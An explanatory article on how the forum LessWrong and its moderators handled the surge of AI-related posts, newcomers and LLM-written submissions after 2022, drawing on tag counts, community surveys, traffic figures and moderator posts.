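# How LessWrong handled the growth of AI posts and newcomers after 2022

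## What LessWrong is and how a post reaches its readers

LessWrong is an internet forum about how to think clearly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, founded it in 2009, and it has become one of the main public places where people argue about whether advanced AI could end in disaster and what to do about it. In 2022, posts about AI began to crowd out posts on other topics. ChatGPT and press coverage then brought many new users, and by 2025 the moderators were also sorting through a lot of text written by large language models (LLMs), the type of AI system behind ChatGPT.

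LessWrong began as an offshoot of the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson started the blog in November 2006, according to the short *LessWrong* encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a neighbouring site. Yudkowsky posted there almost daily about belief, evidence and how thinking goes wrong, then moved to a site of his own where other people could write too. *About Less Wrong* (Yudkowsky, 2009) gave the new site's purpose as "refining the art of human rationality". Rationality here means reasoning that tends to arrive at true beliefs and good decisions.

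The early posts, about 700 of them, go by the name of the Sequences. A book edition of 2015 keeps some 400, and a starter selection has 50. Regular users treat them as common knowledge. LessWrong's New User's Guide, which the lead moderator wrote in 2023, compares this to a mathematics conference, where speakers assume that everyone in the room knows calculus. One of the ideas it expects people to know is "conservation of expected evidence". In symbols, for a hypothesis H and a possible observation E,

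P(H) = P(H|E)·P(E) + P(H|not E)·P(not E).

Today's belief must equal the average of the beliefs one might hold after looking, so if seeing E would raise confidence in H, not seeing it must lower that confidence. Someone who takes a confession as proof of guilt, and a denial as further proof, breaks this rule. A LessWrong commenter can object with just "conservation of expected evidence" and expect the other person to follow. Little of this material is original. Yudkowsky estimated in 2014 that 60% of the Sequences was standard positions, 25% was ideas a reader could find elsewhere by searching fairly hard, and 15% was original.

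### Why AI was always a subject

The worry that AI would push out everything else is as old as LessWrong. LessWrong's *Topic that must not be named* records that when Yudkowsky set up the site, he banned two topics for two months, until the end of April 2009. They were artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and the singularity, meaning runaway growth in machine intelligence. According to a later summary of his announcement, *[SEQ RERUN] And Say No More Of It*, Overcoming Bias had focused too much on the singularity and too little on rationality in the previous couple of months.

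The ban was meant to be temporary. Yudkowsky had co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, and the New User's Guide says one of his "ulterior motives" for LessWrong was the hope that better reasoning would help people think about AI. The guide gives two other reasons for the site's interest in AI. It says that AI is a study of how minds work and so overlaps with rationality, and that many members want to do as much good as they can and decided years ago that AI mattered most. It also describes the people who maintain the site as "predominantly motivated" by wanting powerful AI to turn out well.

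Most of the people who later had to keep AI posts from crowding out other subjects had taken the job because of AI, so the posts were not simply an intrusion on a site about something else.

### Who runs it

By 2015, activity on the original LessWrong had fallen to a fraction of what it had been. Yudkowsky had turned to fiction, and the popular essayist Scott Alexander had left for his own blog. In 2017 Oliver Habryka put together a team to revive the site. The team wrote new software and formally launched the rebuilt site in March 2018. In 2021 it became Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that also runs a conference campus in Berkeley, California. When announcing the new name, Habryka wrote that he had started the team because he believed a failing website was holding back a community with great potential. MIRI still owns the web address.

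Five of LessWrong's moderators appear often in its public debates, usually under their user names. Habryka, who posts as habryka, heads Lightcone Infrastructure. Ruby is Ruben Bloom, a former data scientist and product manager who took charge of Lightcone's LessWrong side in 2021. Raemon is Raymond Arnold, an organiser in the community since 2011. RobertM is Robert Mushkatblat, who describes his job on LessWrong's team page as technical leadership. jimrandomh is Jim Babcock, who was also named in Lightcone's 2021 staffing announcement.

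Most of the moderators also write the site's code, so when they decide that something has gone wrong, they often change the software. They have no comprehensive rulebook. In LessWrong's FAQ, Bloom likened their method to case law: they decide situations as they come up and write down why.

Donations pay for all this. In Lightcone Infrastructure's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a fundraising appeal from late 2024, Habryka estimated that advertising would bring in roughly $40,000 a year, based on 20 million views at about $2 per thousand. LessWrong costs more than $1 million. Bloom saw an advantage in having no advertisements, since the staff have less reason to chase clicks. Without advertisements, though, a surge of visitors brings the moderators more work and almost no money to pay for it.

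### From submission to front page

Opening a LessWrong account takes less than a minute. On the early site, new users then had to earn 20 points from other users before they could publish in the main area. The rebuilt site has no such threshold. Instead, a moderator reads every new user's first post or comment before it appears. If the moderator rejects it, the text goes on a public page of rejected submissions without the author's name, and anyone can question the decision. If the moderator accepts it, the team still watches the author's next few contributions before approving the account more fully.

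Moderators then sort the post, as they do every new post. They can leave it on the author's personal blog, which is the author's user page, or give it Frontpage status. A Frontpage post has to be broadly relevant to the site's interests, likely to matter in a few years' time, and written to explain rather than persuade. An essay on why a training method fails could qualify, but a reaction to last week's news from an AI company or a call to sign a petition probably would not. Personal posts may be about nearly anything, because Bloom wanted members to "bring their entire selves" to the site, but the home page's list of latest posts leaves them out unless a reader chooses to see them.

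Posts also carry tags, or subject labels. The six broadest, called core tags, are AI, Rationality, World Modeling, World Optimization, Community and Practical. Readers can set the home page to show more or fewer posts with a given tag, and LessWrong's welcome page recommends this to anyone who wants to see a different amount of AI content.

After that, votes determine how long people keep seeing the post. An upvote means "I want to see more of this", a downvote means the opposite, and a user who feels strongly can hold the button down to cast a heavier vote. The total is the post's karma. Users also have karma, which is the total earned by their posts and comments, and the more they have, the more their votes count. An ordinary vote is worth at most two points and a strong vote can be worth more, so a post's karma usually exceeds the number of people who voted on it. Comments have a second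 pair of buttons for agreement and disagreement, so a reader can upvote a good argument while disagreeing with its conclusion.

To order the latest posts, the site took over the formula of Hacker News, a technology news forum. In its usual form the formula is

score = (p − 1) / (t + 2)^g,

where p is the points, t the age in hours and g a constant that sets how fast posts sink. An older post needs far more karma than a new one to hold the same place. An essay that nobody votes for in its first day or so therefore drops out of sight, however good it is, unless someone links to it or a moderator picks it out.

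Moderators curate about three Frontpage posts a week, choosing ones they think are especially well written or important. They mark these posts with a star and send them to a mailing list, which had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025. Typically, over half of the subscribers opened the email. This is probably the largest audience the site can offer an unknown author.

The home page has changed since Bloom first described it in 2019. It used to list the newest comments, but by 2025 there were too many for the list to be useful, even to Habryka, who reads the site for about two hours a day. His team built a feed that mixes old and new posts based on each visitor's predicted interests. In Lightcone Infrastructure's December 2025 fundraising post, he called its algorithm "kind of janky" and said it showed him too many old posts, but he thought it was much better than what it replaced.

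### The second site

If the newcomer's essay is good enough as research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, it can also reach the Alignment Forum, a sister site that the same team opened in 2018. Anyone can read the forum, but few people can post to it directly. In *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, the LessWrong team wrote that alignment research had supplied much of LessWrong's value and that open discussion had let newcomers catch up, but that a semi-private forum would better meet some of researchers' needs. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Habryka (2018) named easing new people into technical work as one of the forum's core goals.

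LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum share a codebase and a database. Everything a member posts on the Forum automatically appears on LessWrong, but a LessWrong post reaches the Forum only if a Forum member or an administrator promotes it. Each site keeps its own karma, and LessWrong shows the Forum's score beside an omega sign. According to the Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* of August 2021, it had between 50 and 100 members. Doing alignment research for a living was not enough to become one, because every member can promote other people's work and so acts as a kind of curator. Non-members could submit a piece directly to the Forum and get a decision within three days, with at least a sentence of explanation if it was rejected. In the meantime, the piece appeared on LessWrong, where the administrators could see how readers responded.

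LessWrong therefore receives all of the Forum's output by design, along with a large amount of AI writing that is unwanted on the Forum. The team asked 34 early Forum users how often they wanted to see various kinds of post, on a scale from 1 (once a year) to 5 (a third of everything). Theoretical alignment research averaged 4.4, while ordinary forecasting of when general AI might arrive averaged 2.2. People would normally read that kind of forecasting on LessWrong instead. Bloom saw early on that some LessWrong readers would not welcome the technical material, and he wrote in the FAQ that he was "advocating strongly" for an easy way to filter it out.

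### What researchers got from it before 2022

By August 2021 several hundred people had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments to the Forum. Their work first of all gave outsiders a way into the subject. In the 2024 appeal, Habryka estimated that in 2017 an outsider would have needed more than 200 hours to learn the field from public writing, if it was possible at all, because so much of the knowledge was passed on in conversations with a few researchers. By 2020, he thought, 20 to 30 hours with the best posts would be enough. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind said that year that the Forum had taken the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10". One reader who started in late 2021 with Embedded Agency, the first series on the Forum's recommended list, later reported that it had been a confusing place to begin.

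The site also led researchers to publish work that would otherwise have stayed private. Paul Christiano, one of the field's central researchers, has his own blog, yet he published *What Failure Looks Like*, among his most influential essays, only on the Alignment Forum. In 2018 Alex Zhu, an independent researcher, wrote a set of questions and answers about Christiano's research programme. Evan Hubinger, now at Anthropic, called it the first thing that made him feel he understood the programme as a whole, and considers it a major reason he went on to work on the programme. Yudkowsky also read it and replied in public, so other people could follow a disagreement between two schools of thought that might otherwise have taken place in private. Habryka believes that most of the good alignment research on LessWrong was written only for LessWrong. He was asking for money when he wrote that, and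 he chose the testimonials, but the individual cases are easy to check and fit his claim.

### The strain on the arrangement

An exchange like the one between Zhu and Yudkowsky needs participants who have read the earlier discussions, and so does nearly every step that a post goes through. Moderators and voters have to recognise whether a first essay adds anything to an old argument, or the ranking is of little use. The site has always advised newcomers to read for a while before writing, and those who don't get downvoted. That works as long as newcomers arrive slowly enough to take the advice. In the 2023 guide, the lead moderator already wrote that "many more people" were turning up after major news articles linked to the site, and that its culture would not survive without deliberate effort.

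Weighted voting gives some protection, because a crowd of new accounts cannot easily outvote the regulars. But it doesn't reduce the queue of first posts, each of which takes up the time of a small team of moderators.

Language models made the queue worse in a different way. A long essay used to take its author at least an evening, which kept out many people with little to say. A model can write one as long in a minute, in a fair imitation of the site's vocabulary, and the moderator still has to work out whether there is a person with an idea behind it. In 2025 Habryka described the result as "huge mountains of slop". His team kept reading the submissions for fear of missing a real person who might have become a great contributor.

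## Measuring how far AI posts came to dominate

In October 2022 the moderator Raymond Arnold counted LessWrong's posts by subject for *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days*. Arnold excluded posts that readers had voted below zero karma and charted the monthly total for each core tag over the previous couple of years. In 2021 no core tag covered more than 30% of posts. In April 2022 the number of AI posts shot up, while most other tags stayed about where they had been. By the autumn the home page was often almost entirely about AI.

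The rise began at least seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so ChatGPT didn't start it, though it may have affected LessWrong later.

AI's share rose further when Arnold set a higher karma threshold, so the new posts weren't just weak ones that readers ignored. They weren't necessarily better than other posts either, since as more people interested in AI join a site, posts about AI also get more votes.

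AI's share could grow this much without any other subject shrinking. Suppose, to invent some round numbers, that LessWrong gets 200 posts a month and 60 of them, or 30%, are about AI. AI posts then triple to 180 and everything else stays at 140. The total is now 320 and AI makes up 56% of it, although people write exactly as much about rationality, history and sleep as they did before. In general, if a subject starts with share s and grows by a factor of k while the rest holds still, its new share is

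ks / (ks + 1 − s).

In the hypothetical month, about four in ten posts are not about AI, down from seven in ten.

AI posts may have displaced some writing on other subjects even though the totals stayed flat, since the counts don't include essays that people decided not to write. One reader told Arnold they felt "skittish" about posting on other subjects because nobody else seemed to be doing it. Arnold most wanted essays on rationality from people who had used it to accomplish something, and those people were increasingly working on AI.

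### Why the rise began in April

Arnold's explanation starts with Yudkowsky, who on 1 April 2022 posted *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*. He wrote that humanity was very unlikely to survive advanced AI and that people working on the problem should aim for humanity to die with more dignity. He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of survival. Raising that probability from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about one bit of dignity, the same as raising it from 1% to 2%, so someone who expects to fail still has a reason to do careful work.

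Because of the date, some readers wondered whether he meant it. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* argued in reply that he mostly did, since he had repeatedly talked about dying with dignity in MIRI's published conversations of late 2021. The reply accepted that the odds might be poor but objected to the attitude, because a good player of the card game Magic who is losing keeps looking for the draw that could still win.

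In June Yudkowsky followed with *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which gave many reasons to expect that a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone. In April, Google had announced PaLM, a large language model, and OpenAI DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. Arnold's impression was that the essays and the new systems together persuaded a lot of people that the danger was real, and that these people wrote posts to work out what they thought about it.

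One commenter found this puzzling, because people in alignment research already expected AI to advance quickly and a picture generator was unlikely to shock someone like Paul Christiano. The most likely explanation is that other people wrote most of the new posts. A second commenter looked at some recent AI posts and found that only about 15% of the authors belonged to the Alignment Forum. The share of outsiders was smaller than this suggests, because some full-time researchers weren't members. But an alignment researcher who read both sites also thought that many of the posts came from people who were new to the field or thinking of joining it.

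John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if most of the people who entered alignment between April 2022 and April 2023 did so mainly because of "Death With Dignity". Lightcone Infrastructure quoted the remark in its 2024 fundraising appeal. Wentworth was going by occasional conversations with newcomers, most of whom told him something like "I did not realize how dire the situation looked", or that they had thought MIRI was dealing with it. Newcomers who talk to a well-known LessWrong writer are more likely than others to have come through LessWrong, so his estimate is probably too high for the field as a whole, but it may be about right for the people who were posting on the site.

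The essay can't explain the whole jump, because Yudkowsky had said much the same thing in late 2021 without setting off a comparable one. Money and jobs also contributed. Arnold pointed to projects that recruited people into alignment research, such as SERI MATS, which pairs newcomers with established researchers, and Refine, an incubator for new approaches. An undergraduate who commented had posted about AI safety six times in six months, after posting only once in the previous four years. Recent progress in AI hadn't changed this student's views much, but funding and internships now made it possible to work on AI safety full time.

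It is hard to tell how many posts such programmes produced. By August 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's index of LessWrong tags had 372 posts under MATS and 34 under Refine, a tiny share of all AI posts. But people apply such narrow tags unevenly, and a programme's graduates may write for years afterwards without using its tag.

Commenters had other explanations. One blamed the success of effective altruism, the movement devoted to finding the most effective ways of helping others. This commenter recalled that the usual advice at the movement's conferences in February and March 2022 was to go to LessWrong for anything specific to AI. Another observed that AI gives people something new to write about every week, whereas the Sequences had already covered cognitive biases.

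Nobody has separated the effects of these causes, but they work at different speeds. An essay or a new model can prompt many posts within days, so the essays and model releases are the most likely explanation for the sudden jump in April. A training programme takes months to produce someone with research to publish, so it better explains why AI posts kept coming.

### What a tag count leaves out

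The accuracy of Arnold's count depends on the tags. According to LessWrong's *The Core Tags*, moderators decide for every post which core tags apply. A team member explained in the comments there that they don't do this for the hundreds of narrower tags because checking each new post against even 50 tags would take a lot of work. Only the core tags therefore have fairly complete totals.

A post can have more than one core tag, though the team designed the tags to be mostly exclusive and expected a "smallish percentage" of posts to overlap. AI and Rationality are easy to confuse because both are about minds. To tell them apart, LessWrong suggests that a Rationality post should interest a reader who doesn't care how anyone designs or builds an AI. An essay on overconfidence in AI forecasts might get either tag or both. A post with both tags is counted once in each total, so the totals for all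 the tags add up to more than the number of posts.

The AI tag may also have become broader. The guide to the core tags lists it as "AI Alignment", while Arnold's post calls it "AI". A moderator who followed the older name might not have applied the tag to an essay on what a new chatbot can do.

Some AI posts lack the AI tag. One reader who had hidden everything with that tag kept seeing AI posts that had no tag yet, or only a machine learning tag, and was adding the AI tag by hand. Arnold replied that moderators took a few hours to get to each new post. That delay barely affects a monthly total, but tag counts also miss passing references to AI, which matter more. Another reader who had hidden the tag still saw a lot of them. In early 2023, Jim Babcock set up a language model to apply tags automatically, so a count that spans that date may mix two slightly different standards.

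One commenter had also analysed six months of posts and put AI's share at about 25%, which is hard to reconcile with Arnold's description of AI "massively dominating" the site. The commenter didn't explain how they chose which posts counted as AI posts. Arnold's count used the moderators' own labels and the same rule for every month, so it is more reliable, at least for the change over time.

None of this measures how much AI content readers saw. To continue the invented example, suppose half of the 180 AI posts and a quarter of the 140 others earn enough karma to stay on the home page for a day. Visitors then see 90 AI posts and 35 others, so 72% of the posts they see are about AI, compared with 56% of all posts written. On the real site, AI's share was higher among posts with more karma, so AI posts probably also made up more of the home page than of the full list.

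A commenter asked whether reading about AI had grown in proportion to writing about it. Nobody replied with figures. One person suggested measuring how many of the readers who joined in each year still visited every week, but warned that the results might conflict, because recent members probably liked the new mix of posts more than long-standing members did.

### AI's share since 2022

No one seems to have published a year-by-year count of AI's share of LessWrong posts for 2023 to 2026. The nearest substitute is a running total. In August 2026 Lightcone Infrastructure's tag index had these figures for the six core tags:

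| Core tag | Posts, all years | Share of the six totals |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 20,017 | 43.8% |
| World Modeling | 8,043 | 17.6% |
| Rationality | 5,966 | 13.0% |
| Practical | 4,742 | 10.4% |
| World Optimization | 4,072 | 8.9% |
| Community | 2,881 | 6.3% |

AI had more posts than World Modeling, Rationality and Practical put together. Even the narrower AI governance tag, with 1,132 posts, had overtaken the Covid-19 tag, with 959.

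These totals include the years before the surge, so AI's recent share must be higher than 44%. A rough calculation gives an idea of how much higher. Assume that AI never had more than 30% before 2022, which Arnold's count establishes only for 2021, and let f be the fraction of all these tags that belong to posts from before 2022. AI's share since then is at least

(0.438 − 0.3f) / (1 − f).

The result is 51% if a third of the tags are on older posts, and 58% if half are. The calculation treats each tag as a separate post, and the true share on older posts is unknown, but AI has probably made up more than half of LessWrong's output since 2022. In the 2024 appeal, Habryka likewise described AI as the site's "single biggest topic", ahead of subjects such as genetic engineering, obesity and US shipping law.

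A proper count of AI posts would not be difficult, because LessWrong provides an interface through which programs can download its posts. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of how the site discusses AI risk, used it to examine 884 posts with the AI risk and alignment tags, from the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after. The study distinguished "abstract" posts about future catastrophes, such as a superintelligence that pursues the wrong goal and kills everyone, from "tangible" posts about the misuse of existing systems, for example to write malware.

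To sort the posts, the researchers wrote 32 model sentences for each kind and used software to turn sentences and posts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. They could then measure how close each post came to each sentence. A post's score for a category was

0.7 × (similarity to the closest sentence) + 0.3 × (average similarity to all 32),

and the post went into the category with the higher score. On 40 posts that people had also sorted by hand, the program agreed with their joint verdict 85% of the time. Any two of the human sorters had agreed with each other about 80% of the time before they discussed the posts.

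By this method, tangible posts rose from 28.5% of the total before ChatGPT to 39.5% after it, so most of these posts were still about abstract risks. The researchers put more trust in a version that dropped the least certain cases and placed the rest on a scale from abstract to tangible. In that version, the average moved by 0.41 standard deviations after ChatGPT and by 0.29 after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023.

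A weakness of the comparison is that the year before ChatGPT includes "Death With Dignity" (April 2022), "AGI Ruin" and the many posts that followed them, all about a very abstract risk. If those posts made that year unusually abstract, some of the later shift may have been a return to normal.

### Hacker News and the EA Forum

On Hacker News, the technology forum whose ranking formula LessWrong borrowed, the big jump came later. Gizmodo's *The Moment the AI Hype Cycle Really Kicked In* (2025) reports an analysis by Perkel of AI stories that reached the forum's top ten. There were 39 in the first quarter of 2019, 89 in the last quarter of 2022, and 174 in the first quarter of 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. There were already 337 in the third quarter of 2025 when it was barely half over.

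LessWrong's jump came about three quarters before the one on Hacker News. This is more evidence that something particular to LessWrong and the people around it contributed to the jump in April 2022, since PaLM and DALL-E 2 were news on both sites. The two counts aren't fully comparable, though, because Perkel counted stories that readers had voted to the top, while Arnold counted nearly everything people posted.

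The EA Forum has interests closer to LessWrong's and shares many of its users. AI safety's share of posts on the forum had started to rise around autumn 2021. *EA EDA* (2024), an analysis of everything posted there in 2023, found that AI safety became the most common topic that March and remained so. It suggests that the likely reasons were the release of GPT-4 and an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

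But AI safety came only third in comments and in total karma, behind two topics concerned with the effective altruism movement itself. The movement's older causes also grew despite AI's lead. Over the year, animal welfare rose from 7.9% of posts to 13.9%, and global health and development from 9.9% to 14.7%. They had room to grow because the arguments that had filled the forum after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange with close ties to the movement, were dying down. Most posts there also have several tags, so one topic's share can rise without another's falling.

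*EA EDA* also gives a reason not to read too much into post counts. Few people can say anything useful about the results of a nutrition trial, but almost anyone can produce an opinion about AI from first principles. This may also explain some of the growth in AI posts on LessWrong. Later figures for the EA Forum should be easy to get, since Matt Brooks has collected all its posts and comments from 2024 and 2025 and offered to share the data.

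## Counting the newcomers and learning what they came for

An increase in visitors to LessWrong doesn't necessarily bring more authors, because anyone can read the site without an account and many people with accounts never write anything. Visitors, new accounts and authors therefore need to be counted separately, but Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the site, regularly publishes figures only for visitors. In 2024, it estimated that LessWrong had about 3 million visitors a year, who spent 12 million minutes on the site, an average of four minutes each over the year.

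A small group probably accounts for most of that time. People who answered the site's community survey in December 2023 reported spending an average of 15.4 minutes a day on LessWrong, or about 94 hours a year. About 2,100 such readers would account for all 12 million minutes. If they overestimated their reading, as people often do, the number of regular readers could be higher. Habryka roughly estimated that the site had between 3,000 and 30,000 active users.

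No count of new accounts seems to be public for any year since 2022. The number of posts is public, but it is a poor guide to the number of writers. In November 2025, for example, about 212 of LessWrong's 748 posts came from 41 writers at Inkhaven, a month-long residency at Lightcone's campus where everyone had to publish something every day.

The team once did a breakdown that would answer the question. In *Data Analysis of LW* (2019), Bloom grouped posters and commenters separately by how long ago they had first posted or commented. "New" meant within the past 90 days and "old" meant more than two years ago. Bloom believed that many old users had opened new accounts, which would mean some apparent newcomers had been around for years. There seems to be no later version covering the growth after ChatGPT.

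### The wave of 2023

Many of LessWrong's activity measures peaked in 2023. Lightcone Infrastructure attributed this largely to ChatGPT, "AGI Ruin" and an essay that Yudkowsky published in TIME at the end of March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's open letter had just asked for a six-month pause. Yudkowsky replied that this was far too little, and that governments should stop large training runs everywhere, indefinitely, and be willing to destroy a data centre by airstrike if it broke the ban. For many TIME readers, the essay was their first contact with him or with the ideas on LessWrong.

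ChatGPT and the TIME essay fit the timing. "AGI Ruin" fits less well because it was about six months old when the year began. It may have mattered more to people who found it after becoming curious, and in April the moderators were recommending it to newcomers as background reading.

By late 2024 the spike was over. Habryka thought the collapse of FTX had also reduced traffic to nearly everything connected with effective altruism, though LessWrong lost less than the EA Forum. FTX failed in November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, so the two effects overlapped, and the peak might have been higher without the collapse. Even after the decline, most measures were four to five times their 2017 level and about twice the original site's peak.

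### Who came

In early April 2023, a few days after the TIME essay, Arnold announced stricter moderation in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*. Arnold wrote that many newcomers seemed to have joined out of "interest in discussing AI" and not because they shared the site's standards for discussion. The shift had been under way for years but had become much more extreme in the previous few months.

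In comments under the announcement, a moderator wrote that since the TIME essay, a number of newcomers had called the regulars doomsday cultists or accused them of the "Gish gallop", a debating trick of making more weak arguments than an opponent can answer. The moderator thought this was a fairly reasonable first impression for anyone who knew only the essay, but that another post saying so added nothing because so many people had already said it.

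The moderator's answer to the second charge was that the case for an AI catastrophe has many separate parts, any of which could be enough. Suppose there are n independent ways for things to go wrong, each with probability p. The chance that at least one of them happens is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With five ways at 20% each, the total probability is 67%. If a critic completely refutes one of them, it falls to 59%. That is an achievement, and the moderator said regulars would be excited to see it, but it doesn't settle the matter. To an outsider, the regulars can easily seem to be refusing to admit defeat.

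Other newcomers agreed about the danger and wrote that alignment was doomed. The moderator did not strongly disagree, but thought their posts were poorly argued and showed confusion about what good problem solving looks like. Another group wanted to help and proposed solutions. A typical proposal was to build an AI that does nothing, which would not stop others from building AIs that act. Another was to give the AI a benevolent goal in plain English, without explaining how to make it pursue that goal.

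Other newcomers were in distress. Some were frightened by thought experiments such as Roko's basilisk, in which a future AI punishes those who knew it might exist but didn't help create it. Others wanted help with depression or an unexplained illness. The moderator felt bad about discouraging them, but said too much focus on such problems had warped the community in the past.

Bloom noticed that some longtime users were posting or commenting for the first time because AI now felt urgent. One post from that April is titled "A decade of lurking, a month of posting". Such users look like newcomers in a count of first posts, though they may know the site's customs better than some established authors.

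These descriptions come from people reading a queue of submissions, so they leave out anyone who arrived in 2023 and only read. They may also exaggerate how common bad submissions were, since a moderator has more reason to write about a problem than about a sensible first comment. When a commenter said that beginners' questions weren't noticeably common, Bloom replied that they weren't overwhelming yet but there had been a real increase.

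### Why publicity changes the mix

Bloom also had a reason to expect the new arrivals to suit the site less well than earlier ones. While LessWrong was obscure, people tended to hear about it in places with similar interests, such as Scott Alexander's blog, the economics blog Marginal Revolution or AI research circles. People who would have disliked it mostly didn't come across it until AI was in the news.

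The argument is about the proportion of newcomers who suit the site, so it can hold even if publicity brings in more good contributors. Suppose 100 people a month used to arrive from related blogs, and half of them suited LessWrong. News coverage then brings in another 900 a month, of whom a tenth suit it. The site now gains 140 suitable people a month instead of 50, but they make up 14% of newcomers instead of 50%. Moderators have to read ten times as many first posts to find 2.8 times as many good contributors.

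Bloom also worried about how newcomers learn the site's habits. If they arrive about as fast as established users leave, or somewhat faster, the established users can teach them by replying to them, but if the site grows very rapidly, newcomers mostly meet other newcomers.

### Twofold or fivefold

That spring the team debated whether the number of new users, and similar measures, would double or grow fivefold by the end of the year. Nobody outside Lightcone can check this directly without figures for new accounts, but fivefold growth looks very unlikely. LessWrong took seven years, from 2017 to 2024, to grow four- to fivefold. If it had already doubled by early 2023, a further fivefold rise would have taken it to ten times its 2017 level, and it would have had to lose at least half its activity within a year to fall to its 2024 level. Habryka described a smaller change, the end of a spike.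 A doubling that lasted a few months is quite possible.

The community surveys had 186 respondents in 2022, 558 in 2023 and 279 in 2024. This rise and fall may partly reflect publicity, because the volunteer who runs the surveys, under the user name Screwtape, advertised the 2023 one much more widely than the other two. Mentions on two podcasts brought in about as many responses as a banner on LessWrong's front page.

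The team was probably preparing for a larger influx than the one that came that year. Bloom said that much of the work was an attempt to address problems before they became obvious, because a large influx would do a lot of damage if the site was unprepared. In 2025, the amount of new content submitted to LessWrong more than tripled, although much of it broke the site's rules on AI-written text.

### The wave of 2025

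Visitor numbers rose again in 2025. In mid-December, Lightcone Infrastructure reported 4.2 million users and 22 million page views for the year, based on Google Analytics. It said the number of users had almost doubled, while visits and page views had risen by about 65%.

These figures don't fit well with the earlier ones. If 22 million views was 65% more than in 2024, the 2024 total was only about 13 million, yet the appeal written at the end of that year gave a round figure of 20 million a year. That figure may have reflected the busier 2023. If so, views fell by about a third when the first wave ended, and 2025 was only slightly busier than the previous peak.

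Google Analytics also counts "users" imprecisely, because it usually recognises a returning visitor by a cookie, a small file stored in the browser. Someone who reads on a phone and a laptop normally counts as two users, and someone who deletes their cookies is counted again as a new one. The software may miss readers who block tracking, which is probably a bigger problem on a site with many programmers than on most others. These errors make the total unreliable, but they affect comparisons between years less if people's habits stay about the same.

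In 2025, AI agents, programs that can open web pages while carrying out a task for someone, began to appear in the statistics as visitors. Habryka estimated that they made the increase look about twice as large as it was. Halving it leaves roughly 50% more users and a third more sessions and page views. Some of this growth came from people whom chatbots had sent to the site. Because the number of users grew faster than page views, the average user looked at fewer pages than in 2024.

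Very few figures are available for 2026. Lightcone published its 2024 and 2025 figures in year-end fundraising appeals, and no new appeal seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Similarweb (2026), an outside company that estimates web traffic, ranked LessWrong 38,129th in the world in January, with about three pages per visit and an average visit of just under four minutes. A rank can't be converted into a number of people, and it also depends on traffic to other sites.

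### What the surveys found

The community surveys should show whether the newcomers of 2023 changed LessWrong's membership. According to LessWrong's *Surveys* page, the 2023 survey opened on 2 December, eight months after the TIME essay, so it could include people who had arrived in the spring and stayed.

In *2022 Survey Results*, the median respondent had been in the community for five years. A year later the median was still five years. The share of respondents who had read all or nearly all of the Sequences also barely moved, from 39.7% to 38.2%. The answers on how people found LessWrong, and on whether they worked in AI, show no rush of outsiders either:

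| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found LessWrong through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fiction | 28.8% | 28.5% | 21.9% |
| Through Scott Alexander's blog | 9.0% | 16.3% | 17.3% |
| Through a friend | 13.6% | 11.1% | 12.7% |
| Through another blog | 9.0% | 9.6% | 10.4% |
| Through a search engine | 16.4% | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| Work or study mainly in AI | 18.0% | 15.6% | 15.4% |

The Harry Potter fiction is *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length story Yudkowsky finished in 2015 that teaches many of the ideas in the Sequences. Far more of these respondents still found LessWrong through the story than through the press. Only five people in 2023 said that a favourable news report had brought them, compared with four in a much smaller sample the year before. Readers of the TIME essay might have ticked "other" instead, because the essay wasn't a report about LessWrong,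 but too few people chose that option for it to include many of them.

The surveys miss anyone who left before December, and they probably miss most people who visit only occasionally. In 2022 more than a quarter of respondents had written at least one Frontpage post, a share far too high to be true of the site's visitors as a whole. Critics who came after the TIME essay, had their comments rejected and left would not appear in the results. The figures therefore don't contradict the moderators' account of who was arriving, but they suggest that few of those newcomers became the sort of regular who fills in a long questionnaire about the site.

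The share of respondents who had never posted or commented rose from 28% in 2022 to 42% in 2023, which does look like an influx of quieter people. But the extra advertising would also produce this rise, since a podcast reaches people who follow the community without taking part on LessWrong.

The 2023 survey also asked whether it had been good for the world that LessWrong had become so heavy in AI alignment content. The average answer was 6.7 on a scale from 1 (no) to 10 (yes). AI content was a common write-in answer for both the best and the worst thing about the site.

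In the 2024 survey, 42 people who had been in the community for a year or less said how they had found LessWrong. Nine had come through Alexander's blog, eight through the Harry Potter story, seven through other blogs and only three through a search engine. Bloom associated these sorts of routes with the years when the site was obscure, so the newcomers who stayed may still have been people who would have suited the old site.

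Visitors can be slow to become authors. In a later welcome thread, a researcher who studies AI agents wrote that they had found LessWrong while looking for material on rationality and had been reading silently since 2023.

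## Keeping subjects other than AI visible

After counting the AI posts in October 2022, Arnold asked whether anyone needed to do anything about them. AI seemed to Arnold to be the most urgent problem in the world, and if so, perhaps it was fine for the site to be full of people writing about it. Arnold wasn't sure about nudging anyone away from alignment work, according to *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days*.

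Arnold and Bloom were uneasy all the same, and some people closely involved in alignment research had written in to say they were too. LessWrong had long been a fairly varied group writing about fairly varied subjects, and Arnold thought something good came of the mixture, though it was hard to say exactly what. One worry was that visitors who found nothing but AI might leave, and the site would lose what they could have written about other subjects, such as container shipping or Swiss politics. People on the site probably wouldn't notice the loss straight away.

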